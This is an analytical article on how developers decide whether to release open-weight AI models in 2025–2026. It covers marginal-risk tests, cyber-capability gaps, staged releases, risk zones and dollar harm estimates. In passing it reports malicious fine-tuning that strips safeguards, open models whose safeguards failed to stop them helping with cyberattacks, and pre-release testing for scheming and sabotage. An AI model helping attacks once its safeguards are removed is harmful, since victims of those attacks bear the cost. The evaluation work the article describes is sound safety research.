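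The High threshold served as the upper limit for release. The framework requires a model that reaches it to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI could not have enforced them on downloaded copies. The comparison with open models was a further check on a model already below that limit. OpenAI gave no figure for how large an advance would have counted as significant, so it is hard to know what result would have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues wrote only that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the ICLR conference version, they replaced this with a statement that they believed the "net new harm" from the release was limited (Wallace and colleagues, 2026).

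### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones.

METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. For example, OpenAI added training data on faulty lab procedures and reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA. But METR could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

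METR's main unmet request was for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the finding that gpt-oss was below High may have depended largely on one kind of task. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot check how much it did.

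OpenAI declined three other urgent recommendations. It did not take the best of several attempts on every test, because it expected little gain. It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, although a reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory problems poorly. And it did not estimate how far an open model could supply answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI's reason was that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is fair for those questions, but an attacker with a dangerous task would meet more refusals from closed models and have more use for the open one.

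*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, objects that OpenAI compared its model with "a moving target", under its own framework and without external oversight. The reviewers gave the method some scrutiny but had no say in the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

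### How small increases add up

Marginal-risk reasoning has a general problem, which is that each release raises the baseline for the next. In the invented example, a model that added 0.005 successes a year passed because it stayed under the limit of 0.01. If five developers release such models one after another, each model passes, but together they add 0.025, two and a half times the limit, and a single model that added that much would have failed. The expected rate rises from one success a century to about one every 29 years.

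Defenders of open release reply that a developer controls only its own model, so withholding it changes little if people can already download an equivalent one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, accepts this for models that only replicate what is already cheap and accessible, but warns that small increases can compound over successive releases.

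The defenders are right that a model that exactly matches existing ones adds nothing, but in the example every model adds a little. The reply also depends on what counts as available. A developer still has some control over a dangerous capability in a closed model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the lag between closed and open models as time for cyber defenders to prepare. If an open model matches a capability that only closed models had, cyber defenders lose that time.

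One remedy is to measure every release against the same fixed baseline. In the example, the first two models would then use up the whole limit and the third would fail, even though it adds no more than either of them. Withholding it would achieve little if a competitor released a similar model anyway, so a fixed baseline works best when all the main developers adopt it.

Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases that each add little risk could otherwise bring open models to High. OpenAI's ceiling guards against this because competitors' releases do not raise it. But as long as the criteria for High are unpublished, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close open models are to the ceiling.

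The risk that an open release actually adds also remains hard to measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) describes 16 unsolved technical problems, some of them in evaluation. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

### Which attacker to assume, and how much to test

The result of a worst-case test depends on who the attacker is supposed to be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing:

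- technical sophistication;
- prior knowledge of the field;
- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure;
- money;
- time.

Fixing these assumptions in advance, like registering a medical trial, prevents a developer from adjusting them to suit the result. The assumptions also affect how the test is run. For example, whether a tester should allow a model 5 attempts at a task or 100 depends on how much time and money the attacker is assumed to have.

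Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found little consistency. Magic, an AI company, described an attacker who had the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and NVIDIA described no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open models, have published almost nothing of this kind. By Zhang's standard, OpenAI did fairly well with gpt-oss, since it stated the attacker's skills, data and budget, but it left out how many people were involved and how long they had.

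Attackers can also build on each other's work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and shares the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. The team may not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case.

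Few developers could afford to test every model against an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and doing so would be pointless for most models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends starting with cheaper tests and, if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk, moving to tests with more realistic tasks, longer runs or additional tools. Testing stops once the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. How to weigh the information a test provides against its cost is still an open problem. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI applies a similar idea to open weights. It pairs models that exceed the best closed ones with the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and models well below them with simplified tests.

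Current practice falls well short of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), proposed a set of evaluation practices for open models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the first four practices, and most met none.

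## Thresholds and release decisions for open weights in 2026

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it judged the added risk partly by comparing the model with other open models. A year later, open models were much better at hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

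### How AISI measured the gap

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software vulnerabilities. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest called for ten years in the field. AISI then matched each open model with a closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

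AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack on its own over many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

The most capable open model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. On the range "The Last Ones" it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, hence the seven-month figure. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it plans badly over long periods, not because it lacks hacking skill.

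Cost matters too, because an attacker who pays less per attempt can try more often. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. In biology, for example, open models might trail by much more, or by less. Even for hacking, a gap in months doesn't show the size of the difference in ability. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI's results do not predict whether open models will soon match those advances.

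AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. It was still better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

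### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model and use it commercially. On 31 July, the company explained its reasons for releasing the weights in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which also covers a smaller model, Inkling-Small.

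Thinking Machines' general policy is to choose the most open form of release supported by evidence about both the model and society's defences against misuse. For Inkling, its main, narrower criterion was whether the release would add material risk beyond what existing open models pose. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use, because it did not think being no more capable than those models was enough.

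Thinking Machines tested both models for dangerous knowledge and skills, for compliance with harmful requests, and for their responses to harmful images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the hacking and weapons tests on them. The copies gave no new uplift and were still comparable to existing open models.

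This last test seems milder than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test, in which OpenAI also trained its model in biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only training Inkling to comply with requests. The result shows what Inkling could already do once it stopped refusing, but not how much more capable a skilled team could make it. The company also gives its conclusions without scores and doesn't define how much added risk would be "material".

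According to Thinking Machines' summary, the outside testers reported no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the licence and thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open models. His view supports the company's premise that people could already download similar models, though he was not assessing Inkling's safety.

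The decision was therefore probably easy, and later models may test the policy harder. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company may not release them all openly, and that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse.

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. Security teams might first use the model through an API, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers get the model. Vetted users might then fine-tune it on the company's servers, where the company can still monitor them and revoke access. The company would publish the weights last, if at all. It acknowledges it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step, what should halt the process or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with "stop conditions".

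It also expresses hope that developers can make some models safe enough to release openly by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. Much of biology consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents, so a model trained without those documents might lack this knowledge and still reason well. Early research is promising, but OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss seemed to have little effect.

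### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing abilities that could help both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.AI offered wider access and an API. Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

This account comes from Z.AI's own report with Concordia AI, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It does not name the partners, report any scores or specify a result that would have kept the weights private. Outsiders can therefore see that Z.AI took precautions, but not how close the model came to failing. AISI's July results offer some independent evidence, but they concern GLM-5.2. AISI found the safeguards weak in the open models it tested, so GLM-5.3's would have needed to be much stronger to matter much in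 a release decision.

Others have proposed making staged or conditional release the norm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when the conditions for safe release are unclear. Transformer suggests stricter conditions for more advanced models, with some weights eventually available only to verified users. Restricting weights to verified users is quite different from what Z.AI did. Staged release gives defenders time, but the developer still has no control once the weights are public.

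### A lower threshold for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework sets out when a developer should take such precautions. It adopts the limits in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. A "red line" is an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. There are red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

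The two organisations then consider how much more cautious a developer should be if it plans to publish the weights. They use four dimensions:

- deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and what oversight exists there;
- threat source, meaning the people, errors or model behaviour that could trigger harm;
- enabling capability, meaning the abilities that make a harmful scenario possible;
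- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. Environment, threat source and capability together determine the risk, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb.

Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that an open model should cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the same capability is more likely to lead to harm when the weights are open. The developer of an open model cannot monitor use or exclude users, as a closed developer can, and has to expect people to remove the safeguards.

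This reasoning is sound, but a developer could easily count the same danger twice. Concordia AI and Z.AI want tests to show what an attacker could get from the weights after fine-tuning. If a developer tests a model this way, the score already reflects the loss of its safeguards. The developer should then lower the threshold only to account for the remaining differences, such as the larger number of possible attackers and the lack of monitoring.

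The threshold depends on resilience, which varies with time and place. Better network security or compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA could make it safe to release a model that was too dangerous a year earlier. Open models can help build these defences. But people in any country can use a downloaded model, and Concordia AI and Z.AI do not settle which country's resilience should count when some are much better prepared than others.

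The assessment places a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned. The developer may publish the full weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with safeguards. The developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering an API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
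- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

Concordia AI and Z.AI present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but do not assign it to a zone. If it began in the yellow zone, readers would need to know what changed before Z.AI released the weights to everyone.

The framework also has no numerical thresholds of its own and recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a test for each. Two developers could therefore place the same model in different zones. Z.AI has a commercial interest in which zone a model is placed in because it releases open models itself. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite PAI's July 2024 report for their statement that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open weights.

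### Putting a number on openness

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do give a number for the extra danger of open weights. They estimate how much harm a model would add each year by helping people carry out cyberattacks, then multiply it by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1.00 for a public API and 2.00 for open weights. For each kind of attack, the calculation is:

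added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success × exposure factor

Anterola and colleagues estimate the added harm from ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000. They put the chance of success at 60% because Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs, and they assume each successful attack causes $4 million in harm. With a public API, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million × 1.00 = $12 billion a year. With open weights, it is $24 billion.

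Adding up ten kinds of attack gives these totals:

| Type of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.090, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. The law applies it to property damage from a single incident, so they use it only as a rough guide to annual harm. If a developer adopted $1 billion as its limit, the factor of 2.00 would lower the threshold for open weights, meaning the developer could publish a model's weights only if offering the model through a public API would add less than $500 million in annual harm.

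However, nobody has measured the factor. Anterola and colleagues call the release factors "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting assumptions, and warn against using the model's values for release decisions without independent validation. They list components that should determine each factor, such as who can get access and how often misuse escapes detection, but do not derive 2.00 from them. They also apply 2.00 to both petty criminals and states, although the two would probably gain different amounts from having the weights.

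The dollar figures are uncertain too, because they scale with a $500 billion estimate of annual global cybercrime damage, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders.

More seriously, the calculation barely separates dangerous models from ordinary ones, because most of the harm comes from common attacks such as phishing. Even a model that never completed the range would add about $49.9 billion a year in harm through a public API, or nearly $100 billion with open weights. A limit of $1 billion would therefore have ruled out models such as GLM-5.2, which anyone can already download.

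Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum threshold on the range. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete "The Last Ones" at all within a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs. To avoid acting on a fluke, they require the lower end of the success rate's confidence interval to be above zero. But with their statistical method, a single success always meets this condition, so the requirement adds no protection. They intend the threshold to inform developers' capability thresholds, not to decide releases on its own. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

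Companies that sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), must set their own "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk. The EU's rules do not set a threshold for open release. Providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must still evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

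### The case against stricter thresholds for open models

If the risk threshold is lower for open models than for closed ones, an open developer may have to withhold a model while a competitor sells an equally capable closed one. The open developer loses users, and attackers can still try to misuse the competitor's product. An open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them too. Microsoft led the letter, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open models. Some of these companies sell the chips and computing services that open models run on.

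The programmer who writes as antirez is more concerned with defenders. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't join the programmes that give selected users the best closed models, so they miss bugs they could have found. Determined attackers can get access to those models or retrain open ones. A strict threshold could therefore keep capable models from more defenders than attackers. He doesn't think open models are dangerous enough yet to justify one, but he believes they are close. Once they are, he would want strong common rules, because he doesn't think a company should decide alone whether its model is safe.

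A threshold based only on harm also leaves out the benefit of ownership. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that only open weights let people truly own an AI system, free from its developer's changing restrictions, although the same freedom helps criminals. Concordia AI and Z.AI tell developers to weigh the added benefit against the added risk, but their zones depend on risk alone.

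Like marginal risk, the benefit of a strict threshold depends on what people can already download. Withholding a model matters most when it is well ahead of existing open models, and even then only until another developer releases a similar one. For hacking, AISI's comparison suggests that this may take only months, though defenders can use that time to fix software flaws. In biology, the same delay would probably help less, because developing vaccines and improving hospitals takes much longer than patching software.
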